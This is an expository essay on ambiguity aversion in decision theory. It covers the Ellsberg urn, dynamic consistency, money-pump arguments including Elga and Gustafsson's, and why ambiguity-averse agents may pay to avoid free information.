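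Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare consequentialism to Mark Machina's description of snipping a decision tree just before the current choice, throwing away the rest, and evaluating what remains from scratch.

Now let E be "not yellow". The sure-thing principle for the urn follows in three steps:

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers f1 to f2 at the start exactly when it prefers f1 to f2 after learning E.
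2. By consequentialism, it prefers f1 to f2 after learning E exactly when it prefers f3 to f4 after learning E, because the two pairs differ only on yellow.
3. By dynamic consistency again, it prefers f3 to f4 after learning E exactly when it prefers f3 to f4 at the start.

So anyone who prefers f1 to f2 must prefer f3 to f4, and Ellsberg's pattern is impossible. The three steps don't depend on the numbers in the urn, so if both conditions hold for every event, the sure-thing principle does too. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved how these conditions lead to expected utility and Bayesian updating. Economists had relied on such results before, but nobody had proved them explicitly in a setting like Savage's, where all probabilities come from the agent's own preferences.

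Conversely, an expected-utility maximiser satisfies both conditions. The payoff on yellow adds the same amount to both plans, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. The comparison then depends only on the probability of "not yellow" multiplied by each bet's expected utility given "not yellow". The agent therefore ranks the bets in the same order before and after learning "not yellow", whatever yellow pays.

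The name "sure-thing principle" can obscure how much the argument depends on the two conditions. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) explains that Savage used the name for an informal idea about dominance, which he offered as motivation for some of his formal axioms. Roughly, someone who would prefer f to g on learning that an event happened, and also on learning that it didn't, should prefer f to g now. Ellsberg's choices violate the formal axiom, Savage's postulate P2, which doesn't mention learning. An ambiguity-averse agent can therefore reject P2 for a single choice, as Ellsberg did, without committing to how it will respond to new information.

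### What Epstein and Le Breton proved

A theorist might hope to give up the sure-thing principle while keeping everything else in Savage's theory, and still find a consistent way to update ambiguous beliefs. Epstein and Le Breton (1993) ruled this out in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*. The axioms they kept are these:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
- Replacing a prize with a better one, on any event that matters to the agent, improves an act.
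- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- Whenever the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into pieces so small that changing the prize on any one piece doesn't overturn the preference.

The axiom about prizes lets an observer infer beliefs from bets. If the agent preferred betting on black to betting on red for a prize of 10, but red to black for a prize of 20, an observer couldn't tell from its bets which colour it thought more likely. The axiom about small pieces requires infinitely many states. An urn with three colours doesn't satisfy this axiom on its own, but adding a spinning pointer for the agent to bet on could.

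Epstein and Le Breton also required the agent's updated preferences to satisfy the same axioms and to be dynamically consistent with its original preferences. They proved that such an agent must rank bets by a single probability distribution and revise it by Bayes' rule.

This conclusion is about beliefs and does not imply that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent could have one probability distribution and still, for example, pay extra for certainty when it knows all the odds. But it could not make Ellsberg's choices, because no single distribution fits them. The theorem therefore allows some unusual attitudes to risk but rules out ambiguity aversion.

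Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote Epstein and Le Breton as saying that Ellsberg's choices "seem sensible at a normative level", but also that ambiguous beliefs need a satisfactory account of updating before economists can make much use of them. Weakening dynamic consistency doesn't easily provide one. Tallon and Vergnaud proposed a weaker version of dynamic consistency that does not imply the full sure-thing principle. It allows some models other than expected utility, but those models can't accommodate Ellsberg's choices.

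### Does the agent see the same tree?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the entire conflict comes from a mistake about what counts as a plan. His example is an investor in a start-up that is testing its only drug. The drug has a 1/3 probability of performing regularly, and nobody knows the separate odds of good and bad performance, so her bets have the same structure as those on the urn. The standard argument assumes that she expects to learn only whether the performance is bad. But the company might publish full results or say nothing.

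If she thinks it might say nothing, her choice at the start covers at least two situations where she would still have to choose, one after learning that the performance isn't bad and one after learning nothing. She might prefer one bet in the first situation and the other bet in the second. Her original preference would then agree with one of her later preferences, which Hill counts as consistent. On his view, dynamic consistency applies to the situations the agent herself expects, some of which the theorist's diagram may leave out.

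This is a fair warning about real decisions, in which people seldom know exactly what they will learn. It helps less with the urn, where the agent knows it will learn only whether the ball is yellow. Hill proves that if an MEU agent expects to learn only this and is dynamically consistent in his sense, its set of priors must have a special structure that rules out Ellsberg's choices. He concludes that someone who makes those choices may expect to learn something else. But an agent that fully believes the description of the urn and of what it will learn, and still makes both of Ellsberg's choices, is dynamically inconsistent by Hill's standard too.

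### Any two of three

Siniscalchi has summed up the position by saying that a theorist can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

| Kept | Given up | What happens in the urn when yellow pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity attitudes, consequentialism | Dynamic consistency | The agent plans d and later prefers u |
| Ambiguity attitudes, dynamic consistency | Consequentialism | The agent plans d and still prefers d, because of what yellow would have paid |
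| Consequentialism, dynamic consistency | Unrestricted ambiguity attitudes | The agent never has both of Ellsberg's preferences |

A theorist who gives up dynamic consistency has to say how the agent deals with its coming change of mind. Siniscalchi's proposal, in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011), is consistent planning, a form of sophisticated choice that Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s. In the urn example, the agent expects to choose u and so values its position at 10/3, although it would value it at 20/3 if it could commit to d. It would therefore pay to avoid the news. Siniscalchi showed that consistent planning can be characterised by assumptions about one individual's preferences between decision trees, without the game between present and future selves that economists often use to describe it.

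Giving up consequentialism lets the agent keep its plan, but its choice then depends on payoffs it can no longer receive. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this as bad as throwing good money after bad. In their example, the agent starts with the tree in which yellow pays 0, and can raise the payoff on yellow to 10 by paying S whatever the ball's colour. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and always keeps to its plan. Paying and then betting on red is worth 20/3 − S, whereas not paying and then betting on black is worth 10/3, so the agent pays if S is below 10/3.

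If the cost is 3, the agent pays it and bets on red after learning "not yellow". If the cost is 4, it doesn't pay and bets on black. Yet when it chooses a colour, the two cases differ only in that it has already spent 3 in the first, whichever bet it takes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that economics students learn to ignore such costs and that a rational agent should be embarrassed if it doesn't ignore them.

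A defender can answer that the agent bets on red to complete the bet it paid for, not to recover its 3. The original bet was on red-or-yellow, with a known two-thirds chance of winning. This answer explains the behaviour better than the comparison with sunk costs does. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, its chance of winning with red is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the defender has to explain why the original odds should still matter.

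A theorist can restrict attitudes to ambiguity without ruling out ambiguity aversion entirely. Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is black, instead of whether it is yellow. Every prior gives black a probability of 1/3, so the agent values any act at 1/3 of its payoff on black plus 2/3 of its lowest expected payoff after "not black". If two plans pay the same on black, the agent ranks them in the same order before and after this news, so it has no reason to switch. It can keep both of Ellsberg's preferences, provided that it won't learn only whether the ball is yellow. To keep both conditions in general, a theorist must therefore restrict either the news the agent may receive or the sets of priors it may have.

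## Can that conflict be turned into a money pump?

When the agent in the urn example abandons its plan, it hasn't yet suffered a sure loss. To turn the conflict into a money pump, someone has to arrange the offers so that the agent ends up with less than it could have had, whatever colour is drawn.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein turn the conflict into a money pump by charging a fee. The agent can have f3 for free or pay to enter the decision tree in which yellow pays 10. A naive agent expects to stick to its plan of betting on red, so it values the tree as f4 minus the fee. With the widest set of priors, f4 is worth 6.67 and f3 is worth 3.33, so the agent will pay any fee below 3.33. Suppose the fee is 3. The agent pays, learns that the ball isn't yellow, and updates prior by prior. After the fee, the bet on black is worth 0.33 and the bet on red is worth −3, so it bets on black.

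| | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could have had for free (f3) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What it planned to get (f4 − 3) | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| What it gets (f3 − 3) | 7 | −3 | 7 |

The agent is worse off by 3 in every state than if it had taken the free option.

Some agents keep their plan in this tree but break it in the tree where yellow pays 0, and they are vulnerable to a similar offer. For example, the agent whose priors allow anything from 25 to 50 red balls can have f2 for free or pay 0.5 to enter the tree where yellow pays 0. It pays the fee because it plans to bet on black there, which is worth 2.83 after the fee, compared with 2.78 for f2. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on red instead and ends up with f2 minus 0.5.

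A sophisticated agent foresees its change of mind and takes the free option. Al-Najjar and Weinstein therefore accept that sophistication "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts", although they object to it on other grounds. Sophistication does avoid dominated acts in their decision tree. If it did so in every tree, an ambiguity-averse agent could protect itself just by looking ahead.

### Earlier arguments that used known odds

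There was already reason to doubt that looking ahead is enough. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, studied acts that can pay out in lottery tickets with known odds. He showed that an ambiguity-averse agent that reasons backwards can end up with a lottery it ranked, at the outset, below something it could have guaranteed itself. Elga and Gustafsson list what the result requires of the agent:

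- It has complete preferences.
- It treats a lottery over lotteries as one lottery with the same overall odds.
- It prefers better chances of better prizes.
- It satisfies an Archimedean condition, which rules out prizes so good or bad that even a tiny chance of one outweighs everything else.
- It expects to choose rationally at every later point in the tree, including points it could reach only by mistake.

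A defender of ambiguity aversion can reject any of these. Seidenfeld thought Isaac Levi's theory, which gives up complete preferences, avoids the trouble, and he didn't conclude that everyone should maximise expected utility.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) turns Raiffa's coin toss into a decision tree. In the urn version, a fair coin lands before the agent chooses anything. On heads, the agent can have f2 for free or f1 for a fee of 1. On tails, it can have f3 for free or f4 for a fee of 1. The MEU agent with the widest priors pays in both cases, because it values f1 minus the fee at 2.33 and f2 at 0, and f4 minus the fee at 5.67 and f3 at 3.33. Before the toss, however, a plan to refuse whichever way the coin lands gives an even chance of winning 10, whatever the urn contains. A plan to pay either way gives the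 same chance and costs 1.

Foresight doesn't help here, because the agent makes only one choice, after the coin has landed. Gustafsson's dominance principle is also mild. On this principle, one prospect is better than another if their outcomes can be paired off so that the two outcomes in each pair are equally probable and the first prospect's outcome is always better. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends risk-averse departures from expected utility theory, accepts a stronger principle.

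But this agent doesn't lose in every state. If the coin lands heads and the ball is black, the agent that pays wins 10 less the fee, and the agent that refuses wins nothing. The objection is that the agent pays for odds it could have had for free. A defender can reply that the odds are the same only before the toss, and that after the toss the fee buys a bet with known odds. Gustafsson's pairing also uses a probability for the ball being black or red, which an ambiguity-averse agent may say it doesn't have. That complaint is weak, because this probability cancels out of the final odds, but the newer argument by Elga and Gustafsson avoids it.

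### A proof without probabilities

Elga and Gustafsson, in their January 2026 paper forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, assume almost nothing about how the agent represents uncertainty. They take two propositions, H and U, where H is less ambiguous than U. For some pair of prizes, one better than the other, the agent prefers betting on H to betting on U, and also prefers betting against H to betting against U. Let S be the proposition that H and U have the same truth value. The table gives the payoff of each bet, with 1 for the better prize and 0 for the worse.

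| State | On H | On U | Against H | Against U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S true: H and U both true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S true: H and U both false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S false: H true, U false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S false: H false, U true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If S is true, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U, and a bet against H pays the same as a bet against U. If S is false, a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. The next step in the proof is to determine how the agent would rank the bets after learning whether S is true.

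1. If the agent learns that S is true, it is indifferent between betting on H and betting on U, because the two bets pay the same in every state that is left. It is also indifferent between betting against H and betting against U.
2. If it learns that S is false, it must still rank the bet on H against the bet on U, because its preferences are complete.
3. Suppose that it then likes the bet on U at least as much as the bet on H. In that case, its original preference for betting on H disappears whichever answer it hears.
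4. Suppose instead that it then prefers the bet on H. The bet on H now pays like the bet against U, and the bet on U pays like the bet against H. So it prefers betting against U to betting against H, and its original preference for betting against H disappears whichever answer it hears.

Either way, there are two bets, X and Y, such that the agent prefers X to Y now but knows it will like Y at least as much as X whichever answer it gets. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal.

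The steps assume that the agent takes into account both the states in which S is true and those in which S is false, and this follows from its two preferences. If it ignored the states in which S is false, it would be indifferent between betting on H and betting on U, but it prefers betting on H. If it ignored the states in which S is true, it would treat a bet on H as a bet against U and a bet on U as a bet against H. Since it prefers betting on H to betting on U, it would then have to prefer betting against U to betting against H, which contradicts its other preference.

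Ellsberg's three-colour urn is a special case. Let H be "the ball is black" and U be "the ball is red". H and U can't both be true, so they have the same truth value only when both are false, meaning the ball is yellow. Learning whether S is true is therefore the same as learning whether the ball is yellow, which is the news that made the agent abandon its plan.

The general version covers many more agents than Epstein and Le Breton's theorem. The two preferences need to hold for only one pair of prizes, so the agent may change its mind about which event to bet on when the prize changes. H may be ambiguous too, as long as the agent has the two preferences. The proof also applies to agents that seek ambiguity, since it works the same way if H is the more ambiguous proposition.

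### Paying to avoid the answer

To turn the reversal into a pump, Elga and Gustafsson use what they call a souring, a version of an act that is slightly worse in every state, such as the same bet with a small fee attached. The urn again provides numbers. An agent with the widest set of priors prefers f4, worth 6.67, to f3, worth 3.33. Suppose that it starts with f4 minus 1. It knows that it will face the following offers:

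1. It can pay 1 more and hear nothing about the ball. It then keeps f4 minus 2, which is worth 4.67.
2. If it refuses to pay, it learns whether the ball is yellow. It can then keep f4 minus 1 or swap it for f3.

If the ball turns out to be yellow, f4 minus 1 pays 9 and f3 pays 10, so the agent will swap. If the ball isn't yellow, f4 minus 1 is worth −1 and f3 is worth 3.33, so it will also swap. A sophisticated agent foresees that refusing to pay will leave it with f3, worth 3.33, so it pays and keeps f4 minus 2. But it could have refused every offer and kept f4 minus 1, which pays 1 more in every state.

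The agent starts with a soured act because the reversal may be weak. Once it knows that the ball is yellow, f3 and f4 both pay 10, so an indifferent agent might not swap. The initial penalty of 1 makes the agent strictly prefer to swap.

The seller doesn't need to know anything about the ball that the agent doesn't, because the offers are the same after either answer. The seller only has to make sure that the agent learns the answer if the agent doesn't pay. Al-Najjar and Weinstein noticed that a sophisticated agent would pay to stay ignorant, but they classed this as an aversion to information and didn't call it a dominated choice. Elga and Gustafsson count it as a money pump, so for agents that look ahead, the two main objections to ambiguity aversion concern the same behaviour.

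This tree doesn't exploit naive agents. A naive agent refuses to pay, since it expects to keep f4 minus 1, and then swaps it for f3. The agent has changed its plan, but the result isn't dominated, because f3 pays more than f4 minus 1 if the ball is black. Elga and Gustafsson exploit the naive agent with a different tree, in which it starts with f3 plus 1, worth 4.33. It swaps this for f4 minus 1, worth 5.67, then hears whether the ball is yellow, and swaps again for f3, which pays 1 less in every state than what it started with. A myopic agent, which treats each trade as if it were the last, makes the same two swaps. A sophisticated agent would keep f3 plus 1, so the seller has to know which kind of agent it is dealing with.

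The loss is also limited. In the textbook pump, an agent with cyclic preferences returns to where it started and can repeat the same trades. Here, the agent pays only while it values what it holds more than the act it would otherwise end up with. In the urn example, its total loss is therefore at most 3.33, the gap between f4 and f3.

### A fair coin with unknown odds

A coin example makes the reversal easier to see. Let H be "this fair coin landed heads", and let U be "there is a marble in this sealed box". The agent has no idea how likely the marble is, so its set of priors includes every probability q from 0 to 1 for U. H and U are independent under every prior. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.5.

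Now suppose that someone looks at the coin and into the box, and tells the agent only whether S is true, that is, whether heads goes with a marble or tails with an empty box. Under every prior,

P(S) = q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2,

so even the odds of S are known. But Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | S) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q,

P(heads | not S) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q.

As q ranges from 0 to 1, so does the probability of heads, whichever answer the agent hears. This widening is called dilation. An MEU agent that updates prior by prior now values the bet on heads at 0 and would swap it for a sure 0.4. If it foresees that offer, it values refusing to hear the answer at 0.5 and hearing it at 0.4, so it will pay up to 0.1 not to be told.

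The agent can't point to anything it expects to learn about the coin. If it hears that S is true, it worries that the box is empty, and if it hears that S is false, it worries that the box holds a marble. Either way, what it fears would mean tails. Each worry is reasonable by the maxmin rule, but no single q supports both. Someone with a precise q of 0.8 would raise the probability of heads to 0.8 after one answer and lower it to 0.2 after the other, so the average would still be 0.5. For the MEU agent, the two possibilities balance each other before the answer comes, so the bet on heads is hedged against the contents of the box. The answer removes the hedge, as learning that the ball isn't yellow did in the urn.

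The fee depends on how wide the agent's range for U is and how little the seller offers for the bet afterwards.

| Range for U | Value of the bet after either answer | Sure payment offered later | Most it will pay not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

An agent that knew nothing about the box would give up almost the whole value of its bet on a fair coin, but would lose only a little if it had a narrow range.

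Roger White used a similar coin case in 2009 against theories that represent belief by sets of probabilities. Elga and Gustafsson report that he argued that agents with such beliefs foresee changes in their own beliefs that violate a version of the Reflection Principle, which roughly requires someone who knows what she will rationally believe tomorrow to believe it today. In 2023, Benjamin Eva and Reuben Stern derived a form of dilation from weak assumptions about comparative confidence, without using sets of priors.

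### Testing the premises

Elga and Gustafsson's paper appeared on PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers, in March 2026, and critics don't yet seem to have answered it in print. Anyone who wants to block the pump has to reject at least one of its premises:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns something.
- After learning something, it ignores payoffs in states that it has ruled out (Learning Elimination).
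- Any penalty makes an act worse, and a small enough penalty never overturns a strict preference.
- What it wants doesn't change over time, and it knows its own preferences and the tree it faces.
- It chooses rationally wherever it can arrive without having made an irrational choice, and it takes its own predictable choices into account.

Transitivity is the least controversial assumption, since the MEU, Choquet, smooth and variational models all satisfy it. An ambiguity-averse agent that gave it up would also be vulnerable to the standard money pump against intransitive preferences.

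The argument relies more heavily on Learning Elimination. Elga and Gustafsson motivate it with a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 500. Once someone knows that the number was either 5 or 18, what her tickets would have paid on the other 498 numbers shouldn't affect how she compares them. They stress that this condition is not the sure-thing principle, which they could hardly assume, because Ellsberg's choices are supposed to be counterexamples to it. Many defenders of MEU accept Learning Elimination, and prior-by-prior updating satisfies it. Others reject it and let payoffs that are no longer possible affect the agent's choices, so that it keeps to its plan.

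The premise about penalties excludes agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties. Such an agent picks the bet with known odds when everything else is equal, but wouldn't pay a penny for it. Elga and Gustafsson don't count it as ambiguity-averse, because some expected-utility maximisers would behave in the same way. This exclusion barely weakens their argument, since many of the people Ellsberg described would give up something to avoid ambiguity. The argument also extends to an agent that strictly prefers betting against H to betting against U but is indifferent between betting on H and betting on U. For that agent, the argument needs the further assumption that making an act worse in any states the agent takes seriously makes the whole act worse.

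The agent must also believe that it faces exactly this tree. Hill's doubt about what people really expect to learn applies here, because an agent that suspects it might hear more than whether S is true may not have the later preferences that the proof describes. In the coin case, the seller can remove this suspicion by promising to reveal only whether S is true, provided that the agent believes the promise.

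The premise about rational choice is weaker than it may look. Ordinary backward induction starts at the last choice in a tree and assumes that the agent would choose rationally there, even if the agent could only have got there by choosing irrationally. The standard illustration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass, and the prizes grow with each pass. By backward induction, the first player should end the game at once. But a player who sees the other pass has seen a supposedly irrational move, and it's unclear why she should expect rational play after that.

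Elga and Gustafsson avoid this problem with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a rational agent refuses to pay. It has not chosen irrationally before the later choices, so it will choose rationally there and swap. It can predict this and prefers paying to ending up with the swap, so it would have paid, which contradicts the supposition. No choices follow payment, so the argument never has to predict that an agent will choose rationally after acting irrationally.

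This shows that a rational agent that looks ahead can't choose to refuse. It doesn't show what would happen if the agent refused by mistake. An agent that could trust itself to keep f4 minus 1 after refusing would do better to refuse, but that agent would be resolute, and the proof assumes the agent isn't resolute.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The proof uses completeness at only one step, when the agent learns that S is false and has to rank the bets on H and U. An agent could make both of Ellsberg's choices at the start and still have no ranking at that point, so it couldn't predict whether it would swap. The pump might still work, but the agent's preferences wouldn't guarantee it. Gustafsson's 2020 coin argument doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't assume completeness. It needs only the agent's two strict preferences and Gustafsson's principles about dominance and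 planning.

Neither argument applies to Bewley's agent, since it doesn't have even those two preferences, but the gaps in its preferences may create another problem. Suppose it holds f1, the bet on black, and someone offers to swap it for f2, the bet on red. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. It is then offered f1 minus 1 in exchange for f2. With the widest set of priors, the expected payoff of f2 ranges from 0 to 6.67, while that of f1 minus 1 is 2.33, so the agent again has no preference and may accept. It would then hold f1 minus 1, having started with f1.

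Gustafsson wrote in 2020 that sequential arguments of this kind didn't seem able to show that rational preferences must be complete. He was more confident in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. Such an argument is difficult to make because the agent above is allowed, but not required, to make both swaps. If it follows Bewley's rule of keeping what one has, it refuses the first swap and loses nothing. But the same rule made the agent refuse both of Elga's bets and pass up a sure $5. The agent could instead remember that it once held f1 and refuse anything worse, but its choices would then depend on its past, which violates consequentialism.

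Opinion is also divided on whether gaps in an agent's preferences are a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent could fill the gaps without breaking any rational requirement. Bewley's agent passes this test, because it could pick one prior from its set and maximise expected utility with it. An MEU agent can't use this defence, because its preferences are already complete. The defence therefore covers people who are unsure how to compare ambiguous bets, but not those who firmly prefer known odds.

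### From exploitable to irrational

Even if every premise holds, the proof shows only that an ambiguity-averse agent can lose something for nothing. Elga and Gustafsson concede in a footnote that more is needed to show that the agent is irrational. They say their argument needs a companion theorem showing that suitable agents without ambiguity-sensitive preferences are safe from money pumps, as well as answers to the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. For both points they cite the philosopher Alan Hájek's work on Dutch books. The theorem matters because if every agent is exploitable, exploitability can't count against ambiguity-averse agents in particular.

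For the pump in question, part of the theorem is easy to prove. Let D be the expected utility of X minus that of Y, for an agent with one probability distribution that updates by Bayes' rule. Then

D = P(E) · D(given E) + P(not E) · D(given not E).

If the agent likes Y at least as much as X whichever answer it gets, neither difference on the right is positive, so D isn't positive either. The agent therefore can't have preferred X to Y at the start, and no anticipated reversal can occur.

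The same reasoning applies to any tree with finitely many choices, if the agent knows the tree and understands the offers. An expected-utility maximiser still prefers its original plan when the time comes to carry it out, so it can follow the best plan available at the start. A plan that is worse than another in every state has a lower expected utility, so it is never the best.

Infinite cases are harder. Suppose that someone can name any positive whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better, so even an expected-utility maximiser must choose something worse than an available alternative. Gustafsson suggests limiting his principles to finitely many options, and doubts that anyone could physically face infinitely many. This restriction doesn't favour expected utility theory, because everyone who prefers a higher payoff faces the same problem,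 including ambiguity-averse agents. Endless series of trades are a separate worry, but Gustafsson argues that expected-utility maximisers who look ahead can avoid exploitation there too.

Gustafsson uses what he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to argue from a possible loss to a fault in the agent's preferences. He holds that if someone's preferences are rational, there is no possible situation in which having them forces her to violate a requirement of rationality. On this view, someone with cyclic preferences is irrational even if no one ever offers her the trades in a money pump.

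However, the principle is demanding, because it rules out a set of preferences on the basis of a single decision tree, even a far-fetched one. It also assumes that the agent in that tree made a mistake, which a defender can deny. The sophisticated agent pays because it correctly predicts that it will otherwise swap, and paying gives it the better of the two results it can expect. On this view, the agent pays the fee to commit itself to not swapping, which it has no other way to do.

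## Why would an agent pay not to know?

An agent that pays to stay ignorant so that it will keep to its plan must expect to use the information in a way it now thinks is wrong. An expected-utility maximiser never expects this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Graves also credits Savage with this result in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989).

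### Good's theorem

Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white ones, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. The agent may take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If the agent doesn't know which urn was used, black has a probability of 1/2 and the bet is worth 1. If it learns that the marble comes from X, the bet is worth 2.2 and it accepts. If it learns that the marble comes from Y, the bet is worth −0.2, so it declines and gets 0. The agent therefore expects to gain 1.1 on average if it learns the urn before deciding, compared with 1 if it doesn't.

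The general proof takes only a few lines. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible answers to a question, and let U(a, k) be the expected utility of option a given answer Eₖ. An agent that chooses without hearing the answer can expect

max over a of Σₖ P(Eₖ) · U(a, k).

An agent that hears the answer first can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · max over a of U(a, k).

Let a* be the option the agent would choose without the answer. Whatever the answer is, the best option given that answer is at least as good as a*. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term for a* in the first, so the second total can't be smaller. It is larger if some possible answer would make another option strictly better than a*.

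The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent has a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule.
- It knows that it will do this and will then maximise expected utility, with the same utilities as now.
- Hearing the answer costs nothing, and it changes neither the options nor the value of their outcomes.

The last assumption explains why some people reasonably refuse information. In Bradley and Steele's example, someone is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk when a friend offers to tell her who the murderer is. The answer would spoil the book, so it isn't free in Good's sense. The theorem is also only about averages. An agent that learns the marble comes from Y has worse prospects than before, but it was still right to ask.

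Graves relaxed the first assumption by extending the proof to agents that don't learn anything for certain, such as someone who glimpses a marble in poor light and becomes fairly confident that it is black. But these agents still have a single probability distribution.

### Where the proof fails for an ambiguity-averse agent

Information gives any agent more plans to choose from, because the agent can plan a different response to each answer or plan to ignore the answer. An expected-utility maximiser will carry out the best of these plans, but an ambiguity-averse agent may not.

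Al-Najjar and Weinstein return to the urn tree in which yellow pays 10 in any case, and let the agent choose whether to find out if the ball is yellow before it bets on black or red. A sophisticated MEU agent with the widest set of priors values its position at 20/3 if it doesn't find out, but at only 10/3 if it does, because it foresees that it would then switch from red to black. It will therefore give up as much as 10/3, half the value of its plan, to avoid free information.

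In Good's proof, the agent initially values each plan as a sum with one term for each possible answer, and its choice after an answer maximises that answer's term. This doesn't hold under MEU, because the lowest value of a sum isn't generally the sum of the lowest values of its parts. For example, betting on red has a lowest value of 20/3 as part of the whole plan, but 0 once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow.

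Bradley and Steele explain the failure by treating the agent's priors as members of a committee. Suppose that urns X and Y hold 10 marbles each, 10 of the 20 marbles are black, and nobody knows how the black marbles are split between the urns. If a fair coin picks the urn, a marble drawn from it has an even chance of being black, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1 and the expected payoff anything from −1 to 3. An MEU agent then refuses the bet and gets 0, so it will pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn the coin picked.

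Suppose a committee has two members: Mrs Black, who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White, who is sure that they are all in Y. Good's theorem applies to each of them. Mrs Black would like to learn which urn it is, then bet if it is X and refuse if it is Y, which she values at 1.5. Mr White would like to do the reverse, which he also values at 1.5. But the committee takes the bet only if its worst case is acceptable, and one member will object whichever urn it is. Both can see that learning which urn it is will leave them with 0, so both vote to pay not to find out.

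### Should an ambiguity-averse agent welcome information?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this behaviour untenable. They compare the agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the available data, and think both should be embarrassed. They find the behaviour especially strange because theorists often introduce ambiguity to represent a lack of reliable information, and an agent that is short of information should value it at least as much as one that knows the odds.

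They are right about information that resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the agent must bet on red or yellow, and someone offers to count the balls first. Without the count, each bet is worth 0 to the MEU agent. With it, the agent can bet on the more common of the two colours, which makes up at least 30 of the 90 balls, so the bet is worth at least 3.33. The agent would therefore pay up to 3.33 for the count, while an expected-utility maximiser that thinks every composition of the urn equally likely would pay only about 1.69.

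More generally, an MEU agent never loses by learning which of its priors is correct, because

min over P of max over a of E_P[a] ≥ max over a of min over P of E_P[a].

The left side is the value of choosing after learning the correct prior, and the right side is the value of choosing before learning it. Whichever prior is correct, the best option under that prior is at least as good as the option the agent would have chosen without knowing it.

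By contrast, an agent that learns whether the ball is yellow learns a great deal about this draw but little about the proportions in the urn, and it loses its hedge without learning the odds. So the intuition that ambiguity should make information more welcome is right for information about the odds, but not for every fact about the outcome.

The problem also arises without ambiguity. In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988), Peter Wakker linked departures from expected utility theory to information aversion. For example, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where she can have either the sure $3,000 or the 80% chance of $4,000. She picks the chance of $4,000 if she has to choose before she knows whether she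 will reach that round, but takes the sure $3,000 if she first learns that she has reached it. At the start, she prefers the plan she would follow without that information, so she would pay not to find out before choosing.

All the odds in this example are known. Her information aversion arises because her preference between two prizes reverses when both are mixed with the same chance of nothing. Bradley and Steele, building on Seidenfeld's work, give a general version of the argument that applies to any sophisticated agent with complete preferences and a reversal of this kind. Information aversion is therefore an objection to a large family of theories, and someone who accepts one of them for choices with known odds can't consistently raise that objection against ambiguity aversion alone.

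### Does refusing information buy commitment?

Siniscalchi replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that an agent who refuses information does so to commit itself to a plan. An agent that can already commit never values information negatively, because it can commit to ignoring what it learns, so information only adds to the plans available. This argument doesn't depend on MEU and holds for any agent that ranks plans only by their payoffs in each state.

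In the tree described above, information is worth 0 to an agent that can commit, because yellow pays 10 whatever the agent does, and betting on red is the best plan with or without it. Information is worth −10/3 to an agent that cannot commit, and this loss is due entirely to the inability to commit.

Siniscalchi also used a modified tree, in which the information is worth 10/3 with commitment and 0 without it. One way to get these values is to offer the agent a bet that pays 10 on any one of the three colours. If it hears nothing, its best bet is black, worth 10/3. If it will hear whether the ball is yellow, the best plan is to bet on yellow after "yellow" and on red after "not yellow". This plan pays 10 if the ball is either colour, so it is worth 20/3. But after "not yellow", an agent that can't commit will bet on black instead, which reduces the value to 10/3.

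| What the agent can bet on | Value if it hears nothing | Value if it hears whether the ball is yellow and can commit | Value if it hears this and can't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or red, with 10 on yellow in any case | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Any one colour | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

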